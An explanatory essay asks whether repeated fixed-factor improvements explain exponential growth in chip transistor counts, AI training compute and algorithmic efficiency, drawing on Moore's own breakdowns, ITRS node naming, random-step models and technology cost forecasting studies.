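# Does a fixed improvement per step explain exponential growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency?

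## The claim and the quantities it is applied to

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A common explanation is that engineers keep shrinking components by the same proportion. If they shrink each side of a component to 0.7 of its former length, the component takes up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its former area, so about twice as many fit on the same piece of silicon. If they do it again, four times as many fit, and then eight times. On this account, the number of transistors grows exponentially because engineers repeat a fixed improvement at a steady pace.

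The chip industry wrote this improvement into its plans. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), part of a roadmap that chip makers drew up jointly, defined a technology node, or generation of chip manufacturing, as a reduction of linear dimensions to about 0.7 of their previous size, or to half over two nodes. It listed the nodes as 250, 180, 130, 90, 65, 45, 32, 22 and 16 nanometers. Each of these eight reductions roughly doubles the number of components that fit in an area. Eight exact doublings would multiply that number by 256, while the listed dimensions give (250/16)² = 244, a difference due only to rounding in the labels.

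A *step* is one discrete improvement, the *step size* is the factor by which it multiplies the quantity of interest, and the *cadence* is the time between steps. For chips, the *shrink factor* of 0.7 gives a step size of about 2 in components per area. These terms can be used to ask whether the same account works elsewhere. Artificial intelligence has similar-looking growth curves, and in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) raised the possibility of an "algorithmic Moore's Law" but left open whether one exists.

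### Three quantities

*Component count* is the number of transistors and other components on one chip. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, tracked the count at which each component costs least. Below that count, the maker wastes silicon and packaging, and above it, defects ruin too large a share of the circuits. The lowest-cost count was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he did this by extending a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964.

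For component count, one step is a new node, but shrinking components is only one way to raise the count. Component count equals density times chip area, so a larger chip holds more components at the same density. Moore forecast a chip with 65,000 components by 1975. He reckoned that the manufacturing tolerances of 1965 already allowed a quarter of a million components per square inch, so on his figures that chip would need only about a quarter of a square inch and no shrink.

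*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, performs 10²¹ FLOP. One step in training compute is a larger training run. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, lists three ways to get one: run more chips in parallel, train for longer, or use better chips. Smaller transistors can contribute to the third, but a developer with enough money can take a step in training compute without a new node.

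*Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. One step is a better method, such as a new network design or training procedure. Computer scientists have long compared methods for problems with exact answers by counting operations. To sort *n* items, quicksort takes on average about *n* log *n* operations, while many other methods take about *n*². Neural networks give approximate answers, and gains in their accuracy are hard to compare. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both add five points. They therefore held accuracy fixed, at the level of the 2012 image classifier AlexNet, and counted the operations that later networks needed to match it. By 2019 the number had fallen by a factor of 44. *Increased Compute Efficiency and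 the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the same result as a 97.7% reduction, since 1/44 is about 2.3%.

### Growth rates and logarithmic scales

The record-setting models in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) range from about 10⁵ FLOP in the early decades to about 10²⁴ by 2022. On an ordinary graph, that growth looks flat and then nearly vertical. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal factors, so the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as from 100 to 1,000. A straight line on such a graph means a constant growth rate, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains, and Moore used a logarithmic scale for his 1965 graph.

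Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. Two doublings multiply a quantity by 4, which in base-10 logarithms is 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. The logarithm of a step size is the *log step*. The average growth rate is the average log step divided by the average cadence.

Authors express the same growth rate in several units. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. That is an increase of 400% a year, because the original amount counts as 100%. The doubling time is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 5, which is 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. Training compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, because the base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.7.

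| Yearly factor | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 41% | 24 months | 0.15 |
| 2 | 100% | 12 months | 0.30 |
| 2.83 | 183% | 8 months | 0.45 |
| 5 | 400% | 5.2 months | 0.70 |

All of these are averages, and an average rate between two dates depends only on where the quantity started and where it ended. A quantity that doubles every year for ten years grows 1,024-fold, and so does one that stays flat for nine years and then jumps 1,024-fold in the tenth. Both have the same ten-year average rate, and the same doubling time if it is calculated only from the start and end values.

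### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Unlike component count and training compute, algorithmic efficiency has no natural unit, so researchers measure it in terms of training compute. Suppose an old method needs 10²² FLOP to reach a certain score and a new method needs 5 × 10²¹. The new method needs half the compute, so its *compute-equivalent gain* is 2. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same convention when it calls one algorithm two times better than another.

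Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare techniques that developers add after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They start with a model trained on an amount of compute *C*, measure its score with the technique added, then estimate the larger amount *C′* that a model without the technique would need to reach that score. The gain is *C′*/*C*, which is 5 in their toy example. They warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times more training, since extra training tends to help on many tasks and a web browser on fewer.

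*Effective compute* combines the two AI quantities. In its Gradient Updates newsletter, Epoch AI defines it as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If a developer uses 10²² FLOP on a method with a gain of 2, the effective compute is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is how much the old method would have needed to do as well. Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate of this kind for 2012 to 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in the compute used in the largest training runs by a 25-fold efficiency gain in image classification, and estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold. They called this more speculative than the rest of their paper, which is reasonable because the efficiency figure comes from one task and the compute figure from the largest experiments of any kind.

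Using a single multiplier such as 25 also means assuming that the new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, drop this assumption by writing the gain as a function *f*(*C*), where the new method with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches the old method with compute *C*. If *f* changes with *C*, the improvement is *scale-dependent*. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method with a gain of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

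This makes steps harder to count. With such a method, a developer who runs a larger training job raises the measured gain from 2 towards 1,000 without inventing anything. The added compute is then counted twice in the growth of effective compute, once as compute and once as efficiency. The gain also depends on the *reference algorithm*, the older method used for comparison. A network might have a gain of 100 over a design from 2012 but only 2 over last year's.

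### What "explains" can mean

Someone who says that a fixed improvement per step explains exponential growth may be making a claim about arithmetic, about history or about causes.

The claim is that improving by the same factor at equal intervals produces exponential growth. *Why is Moore's Law Exponential?*, an essay on a personal website, makes the point more loosely with everyday examples. A screw gets a more precise thread, a piece of plastic gets a more accurate shape, and these small gains multiply. The arithmetic is undisputed, but it holds in any field, so it is not evidence that a particular industry did improve by equal factors at equal intervals.

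ITRS used the word "node" only for a reduction in linear dimensions to about 0.7 of their previous size, so the definition partly guaranteed that steps would be equal in size, but it did not fix their timing. The 1994 American roadmap planned for one node every three years, but by ITRS's 2003 account the industry had taken about two years per node. The same shrink factor reduces linear dimensions by 10.9% a year on the three-year schedule and 15.9% a year on the two-year schedule.

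Algorithmic efficiency has no such definition to even out the steps. Hernandez and Brown list the networks that successively held the record for reaching AlexNet's accuracy with the least compute. Dividing each entry by the one before gives step sizes of about 4.3, 2.6, 1.9, 1.2 and 1.8. They summarize the series as a doubling every 16 months, which is a fair average, though the steps were far from equal. Other studies don't model individual steps. Ho and colleagues, for example, built a constant exponential trend into their main statistical model and estimated its rate.

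Even a perfectly regular record would not explain what kept it regular. Our World in Data stresses that Moore's law is an observation about a long trend, not a law of nature. For chips, planning explains part of the regularity. IEEE's *Moore's Law* describes how Intel, TSMC, Samsung and other manufacturers arranged their investment around a new node roughly every two years, and ITRS remarked that companies often treated its figures as targets to reach ahead of schedule. So 0.7 was partly an industry target. The target alone does not explain why engineers kept meeting it, or what resources they needed each time.

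### What a forecaster needs to know

The make-up of a trend matters most to someone who wants to extrapolate it. Suppose that efficiency in some field has risen 1,000-fold in ten years. Thirty improvements of about 1.26-fold each would produce that rise. If similar improvements keep arriving at the same rate, the next two years should bring about six, for a total gain of about 4-fold. The gain would be 2.5-fold if only four arrived and 6.3-fold if eight did, so the forecast is uncertain but usable.

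Three tenfold improvements would also have produced the 1,000-fold rise. If tenfold improvements keep arriving at random moments and at the same average rate, there is a 55% chance that the next two years bring none, and otherwise the gain is at least tenfold. The average growth rate is the same in both histories, so a forecaster who knows only that rate would predict a fourfold gain in both, even though a fourfold gain is impossible in the second.

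Gundlach and colleagues ask whether algorithmic advances in language models come as many small improvements or a few large ones, and whether they follow a smooth trend or arrive in bursts. They expect the answer to make future gains more predictable and to show where research effort would be productive. Scale-dependent improvements complicate this, because the pace of efficiency gains then depends partly on how fast training runs grow. Epoch AI applies this to the debate over whether AI systems that automate AI research could improve themselves very quickly through better software alone. It argues in its newsletter that if much of the past gain came from running a few good methods at ever larger scale, fast progress may be hard to get without more training compute.

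Forethought agrees that this is a reason to expect slower progress at fixed compute, but adds a reason to doubt any such extrapolation. If different methods become useful at different scales, the methods available at 10³² FLOP may have little in common with those found so far, and there could be many more of them. This argument widens the range of plausible forecasts in both directions but, because it doesn't specify a rate, gives little help in choosing among them.

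## When repeated improvements add up to exponential growth

If engineers multiply every linear dimension of a component by a shrink factor *s*, its area falls to *s*² of what it was, and density rises by a factor of 1/*s*². After *n* nodes, density has risen by a factor of (1/*s*²)ⁿ. If a new node arrives every *T* years, *n* equals *t*/*T* after *t* years, so

density after *t* years = starting density × exp(2 ln(1/*s*) *t*/*T*).

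Here exp is the exponential function, ln is the natural logarithm, and the factor of 2 is there because area has two dimensions. For *s* = 0.7, the exponent rises by 0.713 per node. Density doubles when the exponent rises by ln 2, or 0.693, so doubling takes slightly less than one cadence. That is 1.94 years if nodes come two years apart and 2.92 years if they come three years apart.

A fixed shrink factor makes density exponential in the number of nodes, but density is exponential in time only if the time between nodes is also constant. Suppose the first doubling takes one year and each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Density reaches 2 times its starting value after 1 year, 4 times after 3 years, 8 times after 7 and 16 times after 15. At each of those dates the multiple equals *t* + 1, where *t* is the number of years elapsed, so growth is linear even though every step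 doubles density.

Equal percentage steps are easier to explain than their regular timing. In *Why are certain trends so precisely exponential?*, orthonormal (2011) asked why US economic output and Moore's law had kept so close to constant growth rates through decades of upheaval. One commenter answered that careful engineers avoid doing too much at once, so each new ship, bridge or mine beats the old record by perhaps 20% or 50%. This plausibly explains why steps are proportional to what came before, but not why each new record should take the same number of years, as the commenter admitted.

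### Unequal steps

Steps don't have to be equal to produce exponential growth. Because log steps add, over a long period

growth rate = steps per year × average log step.

Any mixture of large and small steps will give a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale if the average log step multiplied by the number of steps per year becomes stable. If log steps become half as large but twice as frequent, the growth rate stays the same.

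Compare four steps of 1.414 with three steps of 1.1 and one of 3.005. Both sets multiply to 4.

| Steps taken | Total with equal steps | Total with one large step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The average log step is the same in both columns, but one large step accounts for 79% of the logarithmic growth in the jagged history. Someone extrapolating from the first three steps of that history would have expected a total of 1.46 after the fourth.

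A simple model puts a number on this jaggedness. Let steps arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per year, and let the log steps be independent of one another, with mean *m* and variance *v*. After *t* years, the logarithm of the total has

mean *rmt* and variance *r*(*m*² + *v*)*t*.

The variance has two parts. Unequal step sizes contribute *rvt*, and irregular timing contributes *rm*²*t*, because the number of steps is uncertain and each extra step adds *m* on average. An idealized chip industry, with a fixed shrink factor and a fixed time between steps, would have neither part, so its exponential growth would be perfectly predictable.

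The mean of the logarithm of performance grows in proportion to time, while its standard deviation grows only in proportion to the square root of time, so the trend gradually emerges from the noise. At a given growth rate, this takes longer if the steps are larger. If all steps are equal, the standard deviation divided by the mean is one over the square root of the expected number of steps. For a thousandfold rise, this ratio is 18% with 30 expected steps of 1.26 times each, and 58% with three expected tenfold steps. If both rises take ten years, the field with tenfold steps would need a century to reach 18%.

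### When a few large steps dominate

The random-step model assumes that the log steps have a finite mean and variance, but some distributions lack one or both. For example, the chance of a log step larger than *x* may fall in proportion to 1/*x*^α. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average log step never settles, no matter how long the record is. If α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, and the average settles slowly.

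In such cases a single step can outweigh the rest. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni, 2018) describes the standard result for independent draws from a fat-tailed distribution, where extreme values are rare but not vanishingly so. The chance that the sum exceeds some very large value is almost the same as the chance that the largest draw alone does. With light-tailed distributions, as *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) explains, the terms of an unusually large sum tend to contribute equally. A decade of exceptional progress would therefore usually result from one discovery if log steps were fat-tailed, and more often from many steps that were each slightly better than normal if they were light-tailed.

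Step sizes must be extremely fat-tailed for their logarithms to be fat-tailed too, because taking logarithms compresses large numbers. In a hypothetical field where one improvement in ten is at least tenfold, one in a hundred is at least a hundredfold, and so on, the step sizes are fat-tailed, but their logarithms follow an exponential distribution, which is light-tailed. Its variance equals the square of its mean, so the variance of the log total is 2*rm*²*t*, twice what equal steps would give. The relative uncertainty in a forecast is the same as it would be with half as many steps, all of equal size. This makes growth less predictable, but the growth rate still settles in the long run.

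A shortage of steps may be the more common problem. MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?* describes a survey of algorithms going back to the 1940s, grouped into families that solve the same problem. Each family had eight algorithms on average, and only a couple of those made the family more efficient. Yet for large problems, 43% of the families had yearly gains that matched or beat Moore's law. A family's high average growth rate can therefore come from about two steps, which are too few to show whether improvements arrive at a steady pace.

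### How compounding fails

Growth is linear if each improvement adds the same amount to output instead of multiplying it by the same factor. If a process makes 100 units an hour and each improvement adds 10, the first improvement raises output by 10%, but once output reaches 200, the next raises it by only 5%.

This may have happened to the productivity of whole economies. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labor and capital don't account for, and economists usually assume that it grows exponentially. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) fitted an exponential and an additive model to US data for 1947 to 1983, then compared the forecasts with actual productivity from 1984 to 2019. The additive model came close, and the exponential one forecast too much growth. Productivity rose each year by about 2.5% of its 1947 level. That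 was 2.5% growth at first, 1.25% after forty years, when productivity had doubled, and 1% after sixty. The additive model also did better in most of the 23 countries they examined, where the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger.

A comment in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* points to a critique of Philippon's work that concluded that exponentials do better on longer runs of data if the comparison is fair. Estimates by Jones and colleagues give this some support. On a scale where US productivity in 1890 is 1, their yearly increment is about 0.02 until the 1930s and about 0.07 by 1950. They place the break around 1930 and find roughly constant increments for the 90 years since, so no single increment fits the whole record.

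The dispute is possible because productivity has grown so little. By their rough calculation, with a 2% trend and 1% noise, the two forecasts take about ten years to move two standard deviations apart, and productivity grows by only about a fifth in that time. The two kinds of growth are easy to tell apart in computing, because a quantity that doubles at its first step and then keeps adding the same amount needs 999 steps to grow 1,000-fold, whereas ten doublings are enough.

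Improvements can also fail to compound when they affect only one part of a total. Suppose a process takes 100 seconds, 80 for one part and 20 for another, and engineers repeatedly halve the time the first part takes. The total falls from 100 seconds to 60, 40, 30, 25 and 22.5. Each halving speeds up the first part by a factor of 2, but the whole process speeds up by factors of 1.67, 1.5, 1.33, 1.2 and 1.11, which approach 1 as the halvings continue. The total speedup can never reach 5, because the second part still takes 20 seconds. In computing, this limit is called Amdahl's law.

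McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modeled a technology whose total cost is the sum of its components' costs and whose designers search by trial and error. In the simplest version, there is one component, with a cost between 0 and 1. At each attempt, the designers draw a new cost at random from that range and keep it if it is lower. An attempt at cost *c* succeeds with probability *c*, and each success halves the cost on average. Successes become rarer as the cost falls, from half of all attempts at a cost of 0.5 to one in a hundred at 0.01. As a result, the average cost after *t* attempts is 1/(1 + *t*), a power law, which falls much more slowly than an exponential.

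When components interact, progress is slower still. If changing one component alters the costs of *d* components, including its own, total cost eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*^(1/(γ*d*)), where *t* is the number of attempts and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a component. With γ*d* = 3, doubling the number of attempts cuts cost by about 20%, and halving the cost takes eight times as many attempts. In this model, costs fall exponentially over time only if the number of attempts grows exponentially.

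The same model can produce smooth or jagged progress. In simulations where one component was much harder to improve than the others, it came to dominate the total cost, which then barely moved until a rare improvement to that component cut it sharply. Where several components that were equally hard to improve shared the cost, their improvements averaged out and the total fell more smoothly. The designers in the model learn nothing from earlier attempts, and McNerney and colleagues expect intelligent designers to do better, so the model is more useful for its mechanism than for its exact rates.

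Improvements may also serve different goals. *Why is Moore's Law Exponential?* contrasts chips, where nearly every advance goes towards a faster processor, with cars, whose makers have spread their advances over fuel use, noise, comfort and safety. Cars have improved greatly by many measures, but no single measure has risen exponentially. The essay derives exponential growth from the fact that (1 + *x*/*n*)ⁿ approaches e^*x* as *n* grows. Twelve improvements of 5% multiply to 1.80, compared with 1.60 if they were added. But the formula is exponential in *x*, the sum of the improvements, so growth is exponential in time only if engineers find the same sum every year.

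### Many factors improved in turn

Vipul Naik's *Stories for exponential growth* (2014) starts from a quantity that is the product of many factors, such as *pqrs*. Naik credits the idea to a comment by Ben Kuhn, who used DNA sequencing as an example. The cost of sequencing depends on how many rounds of reading a lab needs, how long each round takes, how much DNA it uses and how often it makes errors. If engineers cut *p* by 5% this year, *q* by 5% next year and *r* by 5% the year after, the product falls by 5% every year. Algorithms can have the same structure. If an outer loop runs *a* times and calls an inner loop of *b* steps each time, the program takes *ab* steps, so cutting either number by a tenth cuts the total by a tenth.

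A product avoids the problem with summed costs, because cutting any factor by 5% cuts the whole product by 5%, however small that factor has become. Naik claims only that this can explain roughly exponential growth, since it requires each 5% cut to be about as hard to find as the last, which is unlikely to hold exactly. The argument also doesn't explain the pace. Naik asks why engineers who can cut *p* one year and *q* the next can't spend more money and cut both at once. Naik suggests that coordination between firms through industry roadmaps could explain a more regular trend, but calls this part highly speculative.

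A commenter named V_V objected that algorithms can't improve forever, because every problem has a best possible algorithm and every machine has a best possible program for it. Naik agreed but replied that growth can still be exponential over a limited range, as it is for populations.

Matrix multiplication, a basic operation in AI and scientific computing, is an example of progress towards such a limit. The textbook method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ operations. A Russian-language news report, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), traces the later progress. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and others had lowered it to about 2.371 by 2024. In 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the exact value is 9/4, or 2.25, with a computer-checked version for methods that use no division. For *n* = 10,000,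 ignoring constant factors, these three reductions divide the number of operations by about 6, 57 and 3, taking it from 10¹² to 10⁹. After that, only the constant factors can be improved.

These figures are theoretical operation counts, and the proof does not make any actual computation faster. The available gain also depends on the size of the problem. For *n* = 1,000,000, it is about 32,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold. Nobody has proved a comparable minimum for training a neural network to a given accuracy. V_V's objection therefore establishes that gains in algorithmic efficiency must end, but it cannot be used to predict when.

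### The cost record of 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) examined how steady growth rates are in practice, using yearly costs, or in a few cases prices, for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer. They dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them nuclear electricity and crude oil, leaving 53.

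They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's value is last year's value plus a constant drift and a random shock. The random-step model is such a process, with a drift of *rm* a year and a yearly variance of *r*(*m*² + *v*). After a bad year, a random walk continues from wherever the shock left it, whereas a model with a fixed trend line predicts a return to the line. A commenter on orthonormal's post pointed out that US output seems to have returned to its trend after the Great Depression. For technology costs, however, the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

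To test it, Farmer and Lafond put themselves in the position of a forecaster at each past date. They averaged the five most recent yearly changes in log cost, projected that average forward, and compared the projection with the later record. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. If the yearly shocks are independent, the expected squared error of a forecast made τ years ahead from *m* yearly changes (*m* here is a number of years, not a mean log step) grows in proportion to

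τ + τ²/*m*.

The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The τ²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated drift, which is repeated in every year of the projection. With five years of data, the two terms are equal at a horizon of five years. At 20 years they are 20 and 80, so most of the error in a long forecast comes from estimating the growth rate from a short record.

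The errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that changes in consecutive years are positively correlated. The best-fitting parameter, 0.63, implies a correlation of about 0.45. The parameter's value is uncertain, since averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave only 0.25. There was also some evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

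Their best evidence for stable growth rates comes from longer records. When they raised the number of past changes used for forecasting from 4 to 16, the errors fell about as much as they should if each technology's drift were constant. If the rates had varied a great deal over time, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. They also found little sign of heavy tails in the forecast errors, which counts against the idea that a few enormous jumps account for most of the change in a typical technology's cost.

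Faster-improving technologies were less predictable. The log cost of a transistor fell by 0.50 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.24, while that of solar panels fell by 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Across the whole set, the standard deviation was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect this, and suggested that investors may trade risk against return or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations. Another possible explanation, based on the random-step model, is that technologies differ mainly in the size of their steps and not in how often steps arrive, which would make the standard deviation proportional to the growth rate. If each technology's steps are all the same size, a ratio of 0.76 corresponds to about 1.7 steps a year. That number shouldn't be taken literally, because market prices fluctuate for many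 reasons unrelated to inventions.

Many different sets of steps could produce the same yearly costs, and those costs don't show what caused the improvement. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product manufacturers have made. The two usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, as one would expect if production itself grows roughly exponentially. Farmer and Lafond say it has done so for most of these technologies over long periods.

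### Three tests for a record of steps

A record that lists the individual steps allows more direct tests. To find out whether steps multiply, researchers can measure two improvements separately and then together. If one gives a factor of 2 and the other a factor of 3, the two together should give a factor of 6. If they give only 4, their effects overlap or they act on separate parts of a total, such as running time.

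Testing whether the average log step is stable requires comparing the logarithms of early and late steps. A seemingly modest decline in the improvement per step, from a factor of 2 to 1.41, halves the log step. If steps remain just as frequent, it also halves the growth rate.

A stable cadence means about as many steps arrive in later years as in earlier ones. This is hard to judge from a short record. If ten steps arrive at random at a constant rate, there is a 34% chance that one half of the period will contain seven or more of them, so only a large change in pace would be detectable in a record of that length.

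## The historical record of chip manufacturing

Moore's 1965 forecast of 65,000 components by 1975 meant ten doublings, from about 2⁶ components to 2¹⁶. Moore was sure of the rate over the short term and called the longer term "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason for the rate to change for at least ten years. In a 2003 talk, he recalled that he had never expected precision and had mainly wanted to convey that putting many components on one chip would be the cheap way to make electronics. The forecast was still close. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003), Intel's most advanced memory chip in 1975 had 32,000 components, or nine doublings instead of ten.

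### Moore's breakdown of the early growth

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into three factors. The first was chip area, which he took from a graph. The largest chips of 1975 had about 20 times the area of the first planar transistor, the flat design on which later chips built. The second was density, which he treated as inversely proportional to the square of the average width of the lines on a chip and the gaps between them. Lines were about 25 micrometers (µm) wide in 1961 and 5 µm wide in 1975, and a straight-line fit on a logarithmic scale gave a 32-fold gain in density from 1959 to 1975.

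Sixteen yearly doublings multiplied the number of components per chip by about 65,000. Larger chips and finer lines together accounted for a factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". Designers had given less and less of the chip to wiring and to the gaps that isolate components from each other, and had made the components themselves almost as small as manufacturing tolerances allowed.

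| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Share of the log total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 27% |
| Finer lines and gaps | 32 | 5.0 | 31% |
| Circuit and device cleverness | about 100 | 6.7 | 42% |
| Total | about 65,000 | 16 | 100% |

The contribution of cleverness is calculated as whatever the other factors leave unexplained, so any error in those numbers changes it. The total is also a prediction from yearly doubling rather than a count of components on a real chip. If the true total was nearer 32,000, cleverness contributed a factor of 50, or 38% of the growth on a log scale, which is still the largest share.

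In the period that gave rise to Moore's law, the number of components per chip doubled every year. Finer lines alone would have doubled it only every 3.2 years, so a fixed shrink explains less than a third of the growth rate.

Moore used the breakdown to forecast a slowdown. He expected chips to keep getting larger and lines to keep getting finer at the old rates. But the densest design of 1975, a memory made of charge-coupled devices (CCDs), wasted so little space that he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Without further gains from cleverness, he expected the number of components per chip to double about every two years by the end of the decade.

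Moore was about right on the new rate, but the slowdown came earlier than he predicted. He explained in 2003 that his data already showed it in 1975, but that CCD memories in the laboratory had led him to expect a few more years of yearly doubling. Those memories turned out to suffer from random errors, and growth slowed at once. According to Semiconductor Digest, a 64-kilobit memory chip was due in 1976 on the old trend but did not go on sale until 1979. Moore's breakdown of the growth was still useful, because simply extending the total would have predicted a 1,000-fold increase over the next ten years, while doubling every two years gives 32-fold.

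### Where 0.7 comes from

The shrink factor of 0.7 is a rounded √½ (0.707), which halves a component's area when applied to its length and width. Halving mattered to the chip industry because makers of its leading product, DRAM, the main working memory of computers, had for years quadrupled the number of bits on a chip every three years. *Future Prospects for Moore's Law* (Doering, 2004), a summary by an engineer at Texas Instruments, attributes this growth about equally to larger chips and smaller components. A 0.7 shrink doubled the number of bits that fit in a given area, and doubling the chip's area brought the total to four times as many.

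The first American roadmap, in 1994, still named each generation after the memory chip it made possible, such as the "64-megabit node". Later roadmaps named nodes after a length. ITRS used the half-pitch of the metal wiring in a DRAM cell, or half the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. The half-pitch is essentially the average of line and gap widths that Moore used in 1975, so it was a sensible measure of density.

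ITRS then calculated the names of later nodes. It started from 180 nanometers (nm) and halved the length at every second node, which gives 127.3, 90, 63.6, 45, 31.8 and 22.5 nm. It rounded these to 130, 90, 65, 45, 32 and 22 nm. Many familiar node names were therefore planned values, calculated years before anyone manufactured the chips.

### Node names and measured densities

The table lists the main nodes since 1971 with the approximate year each entered production. The last two columns give a processor made on that node, often some years later, and its density.

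| Node | Year | Ratio to previous | Years since previous | Example processor | Transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µm | 1971 | – | – | Intel 4004 (1971) | 188 |
| 6 µm | 1974 | 0.60 | 3 | Intel 8080 (1974) | 300 |
| 3 µm | 1977 | 0.50 | 3 | Intel 8086 (1978) | 880 |
| 1.5 µm | 1981 | 0.50 | 4 | Intel 80286 (1982) | 2,700 |
| 1 µm | 1984 | 0.67 | 3 | Intel 80486 (1989) | 6,800 |
| 800 nm | 1987 | 0.80 | 3 | Pentium (1993) | 10,500 |
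| 600 nm | 1990 | 0.75 | 3 | PowerPC 601 (1994) | 23,000 |
| 350 nm | 1993 | 0.58 | 3 | Pentium II (1997) | 39,000 |
| 250 nm | 1996 | 0.71 | 3 | Pentium II (1998) | 66,000 |
| 180 nm | 1999 | 0.72 | 3 | Pentium III (2000) | 263,000 |
| 130 nm | 2001 | 0.72 | 2 | Pentium III (2001) | 556,000 |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 0.69 | 2 | Pentium 4 (2004) | 1.0 million |
| 65 nm | 2005 | 0.72 | 2 | Core 2 Duo (2006) | 2.0 million |
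| 45 nm | 2007 | 0.69 | 2 | Core 2 Duo (2007) | 3.8 million |
| 32 nm | 2009 | 0.71 | 2 | Core i7 (2011) | 5.4 million |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 0.69 | 3 | Core i7 (2012) | 8.8 million |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 0.64 | 2 | – | – |
| 10 nm | 2016 | 0.71 | 2 | – | – |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 0.70 | 2 | – | – |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 0.71 | 2 | Apple A14 (2020) | 134 million |
| 3 nm | 2022 | 0.60 | 2 | – | – |
| 2 nm | 2025 | 0.67 | 3 | – | – |

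The ratios for nodes down to 350 nm vary between 0.50 and 0.80. The next twelve, from 250 nm to 5 nm, lie between 0.64 and 0.72, with a geometric mean of 0.70. Judging by the node names alone, the industry's steps seem to have become more regular as it matured.

But the later names no longer measure any length on the chip. As early as 2003, several makers announced "90 nm" logic chips whose lowest metal layer had a half-pitch of 110 to 120 nm. The manufacturers told ITRS that they were quoting an average of the half-pitch and the length of the transistor's gate, the part that switches it on and off. ITRS's own 2003 figures for these two lengths were 120 nm and 65 nm, which average 92.5 nm. To limit the confusion, ITRS began to put "hp", for half-pitch, in front of its own labels.

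The gap has since become much wider. According to a 2021 industry roadmap, transistor gates on a 2 nm chip repeat every 45 nm and the finest metal lines every 20 nm. On a 7 nm chip, the same distances are 60 and 40 nm. The product of the two distances, a rough guide to the area of a small circuit, falls by a factor of 2.7 between these nodes. It would fall by a factor of 12 if the node names were actual lengths. A constant ratio between successive node names is therefore not evidence that circuits shrink by a constant factor.

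Transistor counts are better evidence, though a chip's density also depends on its design. Intel made both the Itanium 2 and the first Pentium 4 on the 180 nm node, but the Itanium 2 was 2.7 times as dense. It had a large cache (fast memory on the processor chip), and memory cells pack tightly. That difference is bigger than the gain from one node to the next, so it is safer to compare similar designs.

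| Processors compared | Nodes | Density gain implied by names | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium II | 350 to 250 nm | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Core 2 Duo | 65 to 45 nm | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Core i7, no graphics | 45 to 32 nm | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Core i7 with graphics | 32 to 22 nm | 2.1 | 1.6 |
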